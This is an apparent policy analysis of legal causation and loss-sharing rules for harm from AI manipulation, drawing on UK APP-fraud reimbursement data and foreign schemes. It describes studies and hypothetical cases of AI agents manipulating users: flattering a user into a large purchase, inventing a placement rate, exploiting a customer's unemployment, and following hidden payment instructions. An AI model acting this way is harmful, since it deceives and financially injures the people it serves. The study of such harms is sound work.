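Suppose 1,000 people take a purchasing problem to the manipulative agent in the trial by Sabour and colleagues, and 614 switch to a harmful option. If they had used the neutral agent, 283 would have switched. The manipulation therefore accounts for 331 of the 614 switches, or 54%.

If p1 is the share of people who make a bad choice after manipulation and p0 is the share who do so without it, the probability that manipulation caused a particular bad choice is (p1 − p0)/p1. That probability is above 50% only if p1 is more than twice p0, so lawyers often ask whether something "doubles the risk".

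The abstract of the same paper gives different figures, 62.3% and 35.8%, which produce a probability of only 43%. An English court normally awards the full loss if causation is more likely than not, and nothing otherwise. Whether the court uses the abstract's figures or those in the results section, which produce 54%, could therefore decide whether the user recovers £4,000.

The paper's supplementary tables support the results section. They sort every decision into four categories, and each agent's percentages add up to 100% only if 61.4% and 28.3% are used. So 54% is the better figure, though imprecise. If we treat the 234 decisions behind it as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 66%. But each person made three decisions, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

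The result also depends on what counts as a bad choice. The paper's measure includes people who switched from one harmful option to another, but not those who preferred a harmful option from the start and stayed with it. If we count everyone who ended up with a harmful option, the probability falls below half. The table compares this with results from the other experiments.

| Experiment and outcome | p1 | p0 | Probability of causation |
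|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues: switched to a harmful option | 61.4% | 28.3% | 54% |
| The same, using the abstract's figures | 62.3% | 35.8% | 43% |
| Sabour and colleagues: ended with a harmful option | 85.1% | 51.7% | 39% |
| Akbulut and colleagues: switched funds | 65.1% | 35.2% | 46% |
| Akbulut and colleagues: staked bonus | 62.3% | 52.1% | 16% |
| Salvi and colleagues: open persuasion against neutral placement | 61.2% | 26.8% | 56% |
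| Salvi and colleagues: hidden persuasion against neutral placement | 40.7% | 26.8% | 34% |

In the last two rows, the figure is lower for the chatbot that hid its persuasion, because hiding it made the chatbot less effective. A company that conceals what its agent is doing is more blameworthy, but the lower figure would make it harder to prove that the agent caused any particular sale.

The formula assumes that the groups are alike apart from the manipulation, which random assignment achieves inside an experiment. It also assumes that manipulation never puts anyone off a bad choice. If it does, the true probability is higher. For example, if a pushy agent repelled 50 of the 283 people who would have chosen badly anyway, it would have caused 381 of the 614 switches, or 62%.

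The manipulation must also be compared with what the company should have done. The trial compared it with neutral advice, but a training company doesn't have to give neutral advice and may promote its own course honestly. The closest comparison in the finance studies is between the model given manipulative techniques and the one given only a covert goal and instructions not to deceive. There, the probability that the extra manipulation caused a switch of funds is about 4%. This may be too low, because a model with a covert goal also falls short of honest promotion.

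Finally, the user has to resemble the study's participants. Somebody spending £4,000 of her own money may be more careful than somebody choosing an imaginary fitness tracker. But she may also be lonelier and have talked to the assistant for much longer, so the study could overstate or understate the assistant's effect on her.

### Why courts are wary of these statistics

The leading English discussion is in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause, after breathing in asbestos both at Greif's factory and from the general atmosphere. According to UKSC Blog, Greif argued that it had increased her total exposure by only 18%, far short of doubling it. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the formula gives a probability of 0.18/1.18, or about 15%, that the factory exposure caused her cancer.

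Her estate still won because the courts have a special rule for mesothelioma under which a material increase in risk is enough. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011), the rule exists because medical science can't determine which asbestos fibres caused the disease. There is no such rule for persuasion, so the user in Case 3 has to meet the ordinary standard.

The judges also discussed whether statistics could meet that standard. Lord Rodger distinguished between proving statistically that a defendant probably caused the harm and proving that it actually did. Lord Phillips was more willing to rely on evidence of a doubled risk, provided the studies were sound.

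Judges are understandably uneasy about relying on statistics alone, because they learn nothing about the individual claimant from them. Suppose 100 people sue over the same AI agent, and their only evidence is that it caused 54% of such losses. All 100 would win, including 46 who would have lost their money anyway. If the figure were 43%, all 100 would lose, including 43 whose losses the agent caused.

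Ward (2017), in *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a judge only needs to believe that causation is more likely than not, and that in principle statistics alone can justify that belief. According to notes from a Royal Statistical Society meeting, a barrister said that the courts' current approach to such evidence is unclear. But Ward accepts that the weight of the evidence matters. A single trial in which 233 people made hypothetical choices has little weight, so even a judge who agreed with him would probably want evidence beyond the 54% figure.

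### What the user did before and after

The best evidence usually comes from the order of events. Suppose the user in Case 3 told the assistant that she would start with a trial order of £400. It replied that serious founders commit fully. She asked what would happen if the stock didn't sell, and it said demand was certain. That evening she ordered £4,000 of stock. A judge could easily find that the assistant caused the larger order. But she would have spent £400 anyway, so this evidence supports a claim for £3,600.

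Her claim would be much weaker if she had asked the supplier for a £4,000 quote before she opened the assistant. The company should therefore ask for her earlier emails and budgets, and she should look for them before she makes a claim.

The user's own account of what she would have done is also evidence, but hindsight may affect it. A user who keeps the product after learning the truth hasn't necessarily chosen it freely. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, then let them choose again between their book and a dollar. In the groups that had faced active persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

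### How the same facts can pass one test and fail another

How much influence the user has to prove depends on the legal route. Suppose the agent in Case 2 invents the 92% placement rate and mentions the customer's seven months without work each time he hesitates. The evening before, the customer had texted his sister that he would probably enrol because the timetable suited him. The judge finds that the agent's messages were a significant factor in the customer's decision, but that he would probably have signed up without them.

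A claim for negligent misrepresentation fails because of the text to his sister, but he still has a right to a refund under consumer law. He should claim the refund, and add a fraud claim only if he has evidence that managers knew the rate was false.

Experiments are also more useful under consumer law, because the legal test is based on the average consumer. A study of how hundreds of people responded to similar sales tactics is directly relevant to that test, even though it can't show what a particular customer would have done without them.

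| Legal route | What effect the user must prove | Result for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement for APP fraud | A fraudster's deception led to the payment | Probably fails, because the bank would treat it as a civil dispute |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The false statement had some real influence | Passes, if the company knew the rate was false or didn't care |
| Negligent or innocent misrepresentation | He normally wouldn't have signed without the false statement | Fails |
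| Actual undue influence in equity | Improper pressure affected his decision, even if he might have agreed anyway | Passes, if the court considers the pressure improper |
| Presumed undue influence in equity | He trusted the company and the purchase calls for explanation; the company must then show that he decided freely | Probably fails, because he had no relationship of trust with the company |
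| Consumer-law refund or discount | The practice was a significant factor for him and likely to change the average consumer's decision | Passes, if it would probably have swayed the average consumer |
| Consumer-law damages for £120 of travel | He wouldn't have had the cost without the practice | Fails |
| CMA enforcement | None for him personally; the practice was likely to change the average consumer's decision | Passes, if it would probably have swayed the average consumer |
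| Damages for negligence or breach of contract | He probably wouldn't have suffered the loss without the breach | Fails |

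## Checking what mandatory reimbursement did in the UK

The reimbursement requirement makes payment firms refund victims of APP fraud, who don't have to prove that their bank did anything wrong. Rule-makers considering a similar requirement for AI manipulation will want to know whether firms prevented more fraud once they had to pay for it, and whether customers became less careful.

Most of the evidence comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which covers the requirement's first year.

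### How the evaluators measured the change

The Payment Systems Regulator used its legal powers to collect monthly data from 23 payment firms, which together handle about 95% of Faster Payments. The evaluators also received 15 replies to a voluntary survey and held 25 interviews, 11 of them with payment firms and four with consumer groups.

Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023, before the regulator published its final rules, with October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the months in between because firms were already preparing. Victims often take months to realise they have been defrauded, so counts of the most recent frauds are always too low. To make the comparison fair, Frontier Economics dated each fraud by the day the victim paid and counted only losses reported within six months. This captured about 80% of reported losses in 2023, but it misses much investment fraud.

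After an adjustment for the usual summer peak, losses were £6.1m a month (21%) lower, or £73m a year. The monthly fall ranged from £5.5m to £7.0m depending on which months were treated as preparation. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1m people sent, so a drop in payments can't explain the fall.

The study has no control group, because the requirement applied to every firm at once and the evaluators thought other countries were too different to compare. The £73m is the fall since 2023, and it equals the effect of the policy only if fraud would otherwise have stayed level. Fraud might well have grown without the policy, because more people pay online and criminals have better AI tools, in which case the policy achieved more. But the policy may have achieved less, because some firms had planned to spend more on prevention anyway and a service that checks payees' names expanded to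 more firms over the same period.

Frontier Economics concludes that the requirement drove the fall "at least partially". The Payment Systems Regulator goes further in its announcement of the results and attributes a fall of nearly 35,000 frauds a year to the policy.

### Whether having to pay changed what firms did

The firms with the worst records improved the most. The table shows how the value of fraud changed as a share of each firm's payments.

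| Firms | Fraud received into their accounts | Fraud sent from their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The five with the highest rates in 2023 | Down 52% to 94% | Down 43% to 88% |
| The five with the lowest rates in 2023 | Down 23% at most, and some had no fall | From down 36% to up 64% |

The worst firms also had the most to lose from the new rule. Before October 2024, a firm that held a fraudster's account generally paid nothing towards the victim's refund, and now it pays half. However, some of this pattern could have appeared without any new liability. A firm that had an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway, and a firm with weak controls can improve quickly by copying its competitors.

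The interviews make the liability explanation more convincing. One firm that had never joined the old voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the requirement was "the main driver behind the investment". Its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. Firms that had joined the code, and so already refunded many victims, mostly said the requirement sped up work they had planned.

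UK banks have faced publicity as well as liability. Since October 2023, the regulator has published figures on how much fraud passes through the largest banks and how much they refund. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but few said that the figures changed what they did, and banks that ranked near the bottom didn't clearly lose more customers. This gives rule-makers some reason to doubt that AI companies will improve if they have to publish their test results.

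### Refunds, costs and the net benefit

The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. It rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had joined the voluntary code, and from 16% to 35% at other firms. Because criminals stole less, firms paid the same total in refunds. Customers therefore received the whole benefit of the £73m fall. About £34m of this was losses they would previously have borne themselves, and £39m came from higher refund rates.

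Firms spent an estimated £44m to £56m more a year on preventing fraud and running the scheme. Detection and prevention accounted for £31m to £42m of this. These figures are rough. They are scaled up from what 17 firms reported, and firms found it hard to separate this spending from what they would have spent anyway. The burden was uneven, and at one firm refunds alone rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of revenue.

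| Annual amount | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in APP fraud | £73m | £73m |
| Extra costs to firms | −£56m | −£44m |
| **Net benefit** | **£17m** | **£29m** |
| Assumed fall in fraud that victims had not yet reported | £18m | £18m |
| Growth in APP fraud through international payments | −£39m | −£39m |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−£4m** | **£8m** |

The £18m figure is based on the assumption that fraud that victims are slow to report fell at the same rate as the rest. The £39m figure treats all the growth in international fraud as a result of the policy, which is pessimistic. The table also leaves out any fraud that moved to cryptocurrency, the nuisance of delayed payments, and the distress avoided by people who would otherwise have been defrauded.

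In money terms, the policy may only have broken even in its first year. Frontier Economics thinks the true net benefit is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the policy. Even if the total benefit is close to zero, there is a case for the policy, because customers gained about £73m while the extra costs went to firms, most of which could absorb them more easily than a victim can absorb losing her savings.

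### Where the fraud went

Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the requirement doesn't cover. Consumers' losses from APP fraud through international payments were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21m to £60m in 2025. Cases of fraud using transfers between two accounts at the same bank, which the requirement also doesn't cover, rose from under 2,000 to nearly 18,000.

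The evidence on cryptocurrency is less clear. Losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59m to £153m, but they were growing before the regulator finalised its rules, and Frontier Economics found that they fell slightly after the requirement began. Unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, stayed at just over £700m a year.

Criminals also adapted within the scheme. Some firms said that after they tightened their checks on large transfers, fraudsters told victims to make several smaller ones. The number of fraudulent payments averaged 34,700 a month in the first year, down from 39,600, but reached 44,600 in June 2025. Criminals who want £4,000 from the victim in Case 1 now have more reason to ask for it in instalments, or to have her send it abroad, where the scheme doesn't apply.

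### Whether refunds make people careless

There is little sign so far that mandatory reimbursement has created moral hazard, the risk that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Over the first 18 months, firms refused 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). In the first year, they rejected 0.2% of claims as false. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was rising, but the rise began before the requirement and did not speed up afterwards.

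This is a weak test, though, because the policy could only make people careless if they knew about it, and few did. In a survey of 1,509 people in January 2025, three months after the requirement began, only 24% had heard of it. About half of the victims surveyed hadn't tried to get their money back, often because they thought it was impossible.

People may behave differently as awareness of reimbursement grows. In the same survey, 53% of people who had received a refund before were confident of getting another if they paid a fraudster again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. But confidence about a refund doesn't necessarily make people careless, and a refund doesn't undo all the harm of fraud. Of the victims surveyed, 85% described long-term effects.

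Several firms expect customers to become careless first with small purchases. One told Frontier Economics that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger online has no reason to check the seller if the bank will refund him. The number of payments for goods that never existed rose by more than 10%. The increase fits the firms' theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that criminals moved to small payments because banks find them harder to detect.

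False claims are also hard to count. Firms suspected about 2,600 a quarter after the requirement began, up from 1,500, but all the increase came from medium-sized and large firms outside the old code. Some firms said they had to pay claims they doubted because they couldn't prove in time that the customer was lying.

### Why firms find the caution standard hard to use

The refusal rate is low partly because claims are difficult to refuse. A firm has to show gross negligence, and only the warnings part of the consumer standard of caution concerns what the customer did when paying. One firm said it hadn't refused any claims on this ground because the threshold was "extremely high".

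Among firms that do use the standard, the most common reason for refusal is that the customer didn't answer the firm's questions about the claim. Such refusals aren't evidence of how carefully people pay. Vulnerable customers, who are exempt from the standard, made 17% of claims. The share ranged from 2% at one firm to 38% at another, which may be because firms judge vulnerability differently as well as having different customers.

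Most large firms refuse almost no claims for lack of caution, but one refused 28% by value. If the victim in Case 1 had ignored a phone call from her bank, her chance of a refund could depend heavily on which bank she used.

Firms reject much more money as civil disputes. For every £100 of losses they confirmed as APP fraud, they rejected claims worth £16 on this ground. Five firms rejected about 20% of claims by value as civil disputes, while others rejected 2% or less. Some of the gap comes from how firms record claims, since a bank that settles the question in the first phone call may never log a claim. Even so, if the company's managers in Case 2 invented the government licence, a rejection of the customer's claim may be wrong.

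### How 65%, 88% and 97% fit together

These figures all describe the share of money or claims that firms refund, but they leave out different things.

| Refund rate | Who gives it | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Frontier Economics | All confirmed APP fraud losses, including, at most firms, some that the scheme doesn't cover |
| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator, on its dashboard | The value of claims that firms judged at least partly reimbursable |
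| 97% | Payment Systems Regulator, in its announcement | "Claims in-scope", which it doesn't define further |

Suppose victims lose £100m, and firms accept claims worth £74m and refund £65m. The firms have refunded 65% of all losses, but 88% of the value of the claims they accepted. The £9m difference consists of the excess, amounts above the £85,000 cap, and non-qualifying payments within accepted claims. The 97% figure may also leave out most of these amounts, but the regulator doesn't explain how it calculated that figure.

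According to the dashboard's summary, firms have refunded 88% of "the money lost to APP scams", but this figure excludes rejected claims, an exclusion disclosed only in the notes. In the first 18 months, consumers made about 438,300 claims, and firms judged 301,500 of them (69%) reimbursable.

The 65% figure is the better guide for an adviser whose client has just lost money and doesn't know whether the claim qualifies. Refund rates also ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, so the client's bank matters too, although differences in record-keeping explain some of the gap.

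### Why the banks' figures show losses rising

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that APP fraud is growing. It put losses for 2025 at £576.4m, up 19% (Payment Expert, 2026). Losses then rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316m (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, UK Finance accepts that the reimbursement requirement has improved outcomes for victims, but argues that it isn't stopping fraud.

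Much of the conflict comes from how each organisation dates a loss. UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. If someone paid into a fake investment in June 2024 and the bank closed the claim in January 2026, UK Finance includes the loss in its 2026 total, even though the fraud happened before the requirement began. Investment fraud takes up to 18 months on average to report. It also grew especially fast in these figures, rising by 40% in 2025 according to Professional Adviser's *Advisers need 'robust' scam protections as investment fraud losses hit £221m* (2026). UK Finance's 2025 total also included £116m that people sent abroad or through systems other than Faster Payments.

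This explanation works well for 2025 but less well for 2026, because an 18-month delay before the first half of 2026 reaches back only to the second half of 2024, when the requirement was starting. Timing may not explain all of the earlier rise either. Even without investment fraud, claims in UK Finance's data were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier, according to Frontier Economics. Other frauds that are slow to be reported, such as romance fraud, could explain part of that increase. But if victims are generally taking longer to report fraud, the evaluation's six-month limit would make the fall look larger than it was.

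The evaluation's data also stop in September 2025. The fall in the first year is fairly well supported, but nobody has yet shown that it lasted.

Firms also refunded £316m under the requirement in its first 18 months. The match with the £316m of losses is a coincidence and doesn't show that banks refund everything, because those losses cover only six months.

### What carries over to AI manipulation

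The UK's experience suggests that companies will spend more on preventing a loss if they have to pay for it and have some way to stop it. Banks can see payments, so they monitored accounts more closely, delayed risky transfers and phoned customers. One bank's app now shows customers whether a call is really from the bank, and the bank says reports of fraudsters impersonating it have fallen by more than 70%.

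These methods work poorly when the payment looks normal. One firm described prevention of small, one-off frauds as "almost non-existent". In Case 3, the bank would see a new business paying £4,000 to an honest supplier. Making the bank refund her would shift the loss to the bank but do very little to prevent similar losses.

The company behind the assistant, by contrast, can see weeks of excessive praise and can retrain the model, but it may never learn that the user bought anything. A bank that receives a fraud claim already has the amount, the date and the payee, while an AI company would have to get these from the user and then decide whether the conversation amounted to manipulation. Banks already disagree widely about which cases are fraud and which are civil disputes, and manipulation is harder to define than either.

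The reassuring evidence on moral hazard doesn't apply well to AI persuasion. A victim of APP fraud can't profit from the payment, because the money goes to a criminal. But if the user in Case 3 knew that the AI company would refund a failed purchase, she could order more stock than she otherwise would, keep the profit if it sold, and blame the assistant if it didn't.

Displacement would probably carry over to a similar rule for AI. Fraudsters moved some of their activity to international payments within about a year, and a company that wanted a manipulative sales agent could move to a model or supplier outside the rule at least as easily.

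It would also be harder to tell whether such a rule had worked. The evaluators could compare losses before and after October 2024 because banks had kept records of APP fraud since 2023 or earlier. No one appears to keep similar records of money lost to AI manipulation, so a rule-maker would need to start collecting them well before any rule took effect.

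## Writing a loss-sharing rule for AI manipulation

Under existing law, the user in Case 3 bears almost all of her £4,000 loss, and the owner in Case 4 has an uncertain claim. A rule-maker who wants to change this has to decide which losses to cover and who should pay for them. Lawyers and economists have developed tests for similar questions about accidents, forged cheques and stolen cards, and those tests are a good place to start.

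### Tests for choosing who pays

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a developer could spend £1 per user to stop its assistant from pressing doubtful users to buy things, while each user would have to pay £50 for independent advice that gave the same protection. Under this test, the developer should bear the loss even if it did nothing wrong.

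A user has to realise that there is something to refuse before she can say no, so she may not be the cheapest cost avoider even though refusing is free. People often misjudge small risks, and manipulation makes their judgement worse, so the prospect of bearing the loss won't do much to make a manipulated person careful. It is more likely to affect decisions she makes when she isn't being manipulated, such as how much authority to give an AI agent.

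Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin's article *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987) gives a rule three aims: to spread losses, to reduce them and to assign them cheaply. Spreading matters because £4,000 may be all of one user's savings but is only 4p each for 100,000 subscribers. Reducing losses includes finding new ways to prevent them, which favours putting liability on a party that can experiment. Assigning losses cheaply favours simple rules, since spending £3,000 on experts to allocate a £4,000 loss is wasteful even if they reach the right answer.

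These aims conflict in Case 3. The company behind the assistant can spread the loss and retrain the model, but someone would have to read several weeks of chat to decide whether the company should pay. Leaving the loss with the user costs nothing to administer.

Fairness is also a reason to make a seller return £4,000 it gained by manipulating a customer, even if the customer could have avoided the loss more easily. This argument is weaker against the company in Case 3, which earned £60. Its lawyers would also argue that the user made her own choice, and that other subscribers shouldn't pay for it through higher prices. Those are good reasons to leave her with the cost of an ordinary bad decision, but they are weaker the more the assistant interfered with her reasoning. A rule that relies on users being careful is also hardest on people who are grieving, lonely or ill, because they may be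 least able to protect themselves.

### Why no fixed split may work

Suppose manipulative AI sales agents cause £1m of losses a year. The developer could retrain the model, the seller could check its agent's instructions and chats, and the bank could phone customers before processing suspicious payments. Each measure would prevent different losses.

| Party | Losses it can prevent | Cost | Share of losses it must bear before it will invest |
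|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | £400,000 | £150,000 | More than 37.5% |
| Seller | £150,000 | £100,000 | More than 66.7% |
| Bank | £200,000 | £200,000 | More than 100% |

A party that bears 30% of the losses saves 30p for every £1 of loss it prevents. A party will therefore pay for prevention only if its share of the losses is greater than the cost of prevention divided by the loss prevented. For the developer, that threshold is £150,000/£400,000, or 37.5%.

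The best result is for the developer and the seller to invest and the bank to do nothing. Losses would fall to £450,000 and prevention would cost £250,000, a total of £700,000. But the developer and the seller will both invest only if their shares of the losses add up to more than 104%, so no division of the losses achieves this.

| Rule | Who invests | Losses left | Cost of prevention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
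| Users bear everything | Nobody | £1,000,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| Developer 50%, seller 50% | Developer | £600,000 | £150,000 | £750,000 |
| Developer 30%, seller 70% | Seller | £850,000 | £100,000 | £950,000 |
| A firm that fails to take its own worthwhile precaution bears all the losses | Developer and seller | £450,000 | £250,000 | £700,000 |

Contracts could solve the problem if there were only one seller. If it bore all the losses, it would pay the developer £150,000 to retrain the model and save £400,000. With 1,000 small sellers, each would prefer somebody else to pay. Another solution is to charge the firms more than 100% of the loss between them, for example 40% to the developer and 70% to the seller. Users would get their money back, and the extra 10% would go to a public fund, like a fine.

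The last row of the table shows a rule based on duties instead. Both firms comply because complying costs much less than bearing £1m of losses. But £450,000 of losses remain even though nobody has broken a duty. If users bear them, the rule does little to spread losses. The rule-maker also has to know which precautions are worthwhile, and firms have no reason to look for better ones.

It therefore seems best to combine the two methods. If only one firm breaks its duty, it pays for everything, and if both comply, they share the remaining losses equally. The developer would then pay £375,000 if both complied (£150,000 for retraining and £225,000 in refunds) and £850,000 if it alone did not. The seller would pay £325,000 if both complied and £600,000 if it alone did not. Both would comply, users would get refunds, and each firm would still save money by finding a better precaution.

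### Four schemes for sharing fraud losses

No country appears to have a reimbursement rule written for AI manipulation. The nearest proposal is Freshfields' suggestion to extend the UK's model for authorised push payment (APP) fraud to payments by AI agents. But several existing schemes allocate losses using fixed shares, duties or both.

| Scheme | Who pays | Does it cover authorised payments? | Position in early December 2026 |
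|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement requirement | Sending and receiving payment firms, half each | Yes, if a fraudster deceived the customer | In force |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | The bank if it broke a duty, otherwise the telecoms company if it did, otherwise the customer | No | In force |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Any regulated firm that broke a duty, with shared liability possible | Yes, if the scam involved deception | Enacted; binds a sector once the minister designates it |
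| EU Payment Services Regulation | Mainly payment firms; platforms repay them in some cases | Some | Not yet law |

The Payments Association's *The new origin of APP fraud* describes the UK's equal split of fraud losses as a deliberate choice to give both payment firms a reason to prevent fraud. But the split also gives each firm less reason to prevent it than bearing the full loss would. A bank that bears half the losses gains from a precaution only if the precaution costs less than half of the losses it prevents.

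Singapore's framework began in December 2024. As Goh and Tok explain in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, banks must impose a 12-hour cooling-off period when someone logs in on a new device, send real-time alerts and let customers freeze their own accounts. Telecoms companies must filter out texts with malicious links. *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, an infographic from the telecoms regulator, IMDA, justifies putting banks first on the grounds that they look after customers' money and can stop it leaving.

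This order makes claims easy to decide, because nobody has to argue about percentages. But if the bank has broken a duty, the telecoms company pays nothing, even if it broke one too. The framework also covers only victims who type their login details into a fake website, after which the fraudster makes the payment. According to *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from MAS, the country's central bank, 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025 involved payments that victims made or authorised themselves. The framework would not cover Cases 1 to 3.

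Singapore is dealing with platforms separately, through new codes that require large social media companies to verify advertisers and accept financial adverts aimed at Singapore only from licensed firms. Xinhua's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* (2026) reports that companies must comply by 31 January 2027. The proposed penalties of up to S$10m would not reimburse victims.

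Australia's Parliament passed its framework in February 2025. The government planned to start with banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, including social media. Covered firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and victims can seek compensation from those that don't. Australia's framework would suit Case 1 better than Singapore's, because a platform that advertised the chatbot could have to pay. But victims get no automatic refund and still have to show that a firm failed to take reasonable steps.

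The EU's regulation is close to becoming law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states' governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. According to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026), a committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. It would apply 21 months after entering into force, so probably from late 2028.

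Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a bank must refund a consumer whom a fraudster manipulated by posing as that bank and using its communication channels. The victim in Case 1 couldn't use this rule, because the chatbot posed as an investment adviser. She might have a claim under another rule, which requires a bank to suspend a payment when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank doesn't, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself to justify suspicion.

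The regulation also makes a platform repay a payment firm if the platform knew about illegal content and didn't remove it promptly, and the content led to an unauthorised payment or to fraud by someone posing as the bank. René Repasi, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, called this "a win" in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. But a platform that ignored reports about the chatbot in Case 1 wouldn't have to repay the bank, because the victim authorised the payment and nobody posed as her bank. Because the rule applies to companies that store other people's content, it also doesn't fit an assistant that manipulates users with words it generates itself.

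Payment firms and their critics disagree about whether platforms should pay. The Payments Association, which represents payment companies, points out that 66% of APP fraud cases reported in the first half of 2025 began online, before any bank was involved. *Shared Liability*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, criticised an earlier and broader EU plan to make platforms share losses, noting that payment firms oversee and control the transactions. Both arguments are about control, but over different stages of the fraud. CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, says the EU text imposes weaker duties to cooperate on companies outside the payments industry.

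### What should trigger a refund

The simplest option is to cover only fraud. This would be hard to abuse, but it would leave out Case 3 and most versions of Case 2. Covering every loss from manipulation would include them all, but claims handlers would have to apply a concept that scholars still can't agree on.

A list of specific tactics is more practical. A refund could be available if the AI did any of the following before the user paid:

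- made a false statement of fact about the product or its likely returns
- brought up a personal weakness after the user had declined to buy
- urged a particular purchase after the user had expressed doubt, without mentioning the main risks
- followed payment instructions that someone had hidden in a document or website

A claims handler can look for each of these in a chat log, but companies can adapt. For example, an agent might start playing on a customer's fears before he has a chance to decline. If rejected claims increasingly show pressure that falls just outside the list, the list is too narrow. If claims rise whenever the economy slows, even though the models haven't changed, people are probably using the rule to recover losses caused by bad luck.

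### Proof or presumption

Requiring users to prove that manipulation caused their decision protects companies from paying for losses they didn't cause, but users rarely have the necessary evidence. The alternative is to presume causation if the conversation log contains a tactic listed in the rule and the user paid within 30 days. The company then has to refund her unless it shows that she would have paid anyway, for example with an earlier message in which she said she had already decided.

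The company should also lose if it can't produce the log. The EU text uses a similar rule for banks, which must refund a customer if they can't provide evidence that both the sending and receiving bank monitored the payment.

A third option is to pay users in proportion to the probability that the AI caused their loss. If experiments suggested a probability of 43%, a user who lost £4,000 would get £1,720, and at 54% she would get £2,160. This avoids the all-or-nothing result of the ordinary standard, and in theory makes companies pay about the right total. But it underpays everyone the AI did influence, and there are too few good experiments to set a percentage for each kind of product.

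A presumption seems better for now. It is too strong if companies fail to rebut it even when users had clearly made up their minds beforehand. If an ombudsman overturns most of the companies' refusals, the companies are claiming to have rebutted it without good evidence.

### Payers and shares

If the seller ran the AI and received the price, it should refund all of it. It can still claim against its software supplier.

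When the money went to someone else, the deployer is the best company to refund the user, because the user knows its name and it usually has the conversation log. It can then recover some or all of the refund from the developer. Making banks contribute would spread losses widely, and banks already have departments that handle claims, but they can do little to prevent the losses except in cases of fraud.

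A fixed split of the loss between deployer and developer is quick to apply, while a split based on duties gives each company a stronger reason to prevent losses. The combined rule from the worked example would keep most of both advantages. The user would get her refund whether or not either company had broken a duty, and the duties would only determine which company paid.

The deployer's duties might be to review a sample of chats each month and respond to complaints, and the developer's might be to test each new model for pressure and flattery. If losses stay level while both companies produce more compliance documents, the duties are the wrong ones. A rise in disputes between the companies would suggest the duties are too vague.

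### Caps and excesses

A cap on each claim protects companies against a few very large losses without affecting most users. But one faulty update can also cause an AI system to manipulate many people at once, a problem banks rarely face. If 100,000 users each lost £4,000, refunds would cost £400m.

A limit on the total compensation for each update would make this risk easier to insure. But with a limit of £100m, each of those users would get only £1,000, and the company would have less reason to fix the model once it had reached the limit. One compromise is to apply the limit only if the company withdrew the update promptly after learning of the problem. The limit is too low if companies often reach it.

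Lawmakers usually keep the excess small for stolen cards. *Private Disordering*, an article on US payment cards, defends the federal limits on consumers' losses from unauthorised payments, and the EU text generally caps those losses at €50. These limits make sense because a careless cardholder gains nothing when a thief uses the card.

Someone who buys stock hoping for a profit is in a different position. Suppose the user in Case 3 has a one in four chance of selling her £4,000 of stock for £8,000, and otherwise gets nothing. On average she loses £2,000, so she shouldn't buy it. If the AI company promises a full refund when the stock doesn't sell, she gains £1,000 on average. A 25% excess reduces this gain to £250, and the purchase remains attractive unless the excess is at least a third.

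It would therefore be reasonable for users to bear a flat £100 of the loss on ordinary purchases, but around 40% would be better for purchases made to earn money. Bearing 40% is hard on people whom an assistant badly misled. The rule-maker could reduce that percentage if users rarely claim for speculative purchases, and should raise it if a growing proportion of claims involve purchases that were unlikely to pay off.

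### The user's own care, and exclusions

A rule could ignore the user's carelessness, refuse a refund to a user who was grossly negligent, or reduce the refund by the user's share of the blame. Reducing the refund is fairest in theory, but it would give companies a reason to allege some carelessness in every claim. A gross negligence test leads to fewer arguments, though it can be harsh because the user recovers either everything or nothing.

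CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (2026) reports that a Singapore tribunal left a man with his loss because it considered him grossly negligent for ignoring several warnings and notifications from his bank. A rule for AI manipulation could treat ignored warnings the same way, provided they reach the user outside the chat. A warning inside the chat is much less useful, because the assistant can persuade the user to ignore it. If some companies refuse far more claims for carelessness than others with similar users, the standard needs clearer guidance.

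The rule should exclude losses that another scheme already refunds, and purchases where the user asked the AI to argue for buying. A minimum claim, such as £50, would reduce administrative costs but exclude the companion app users who each spent £40. A regulator could instead order the company to refund all of them without requiring individual claims. If the regulator lacked that power, companies might keep manipulative sales just below the minimum, and a cluster of purchases at £49 would be a clear sign of this.

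### Disputes

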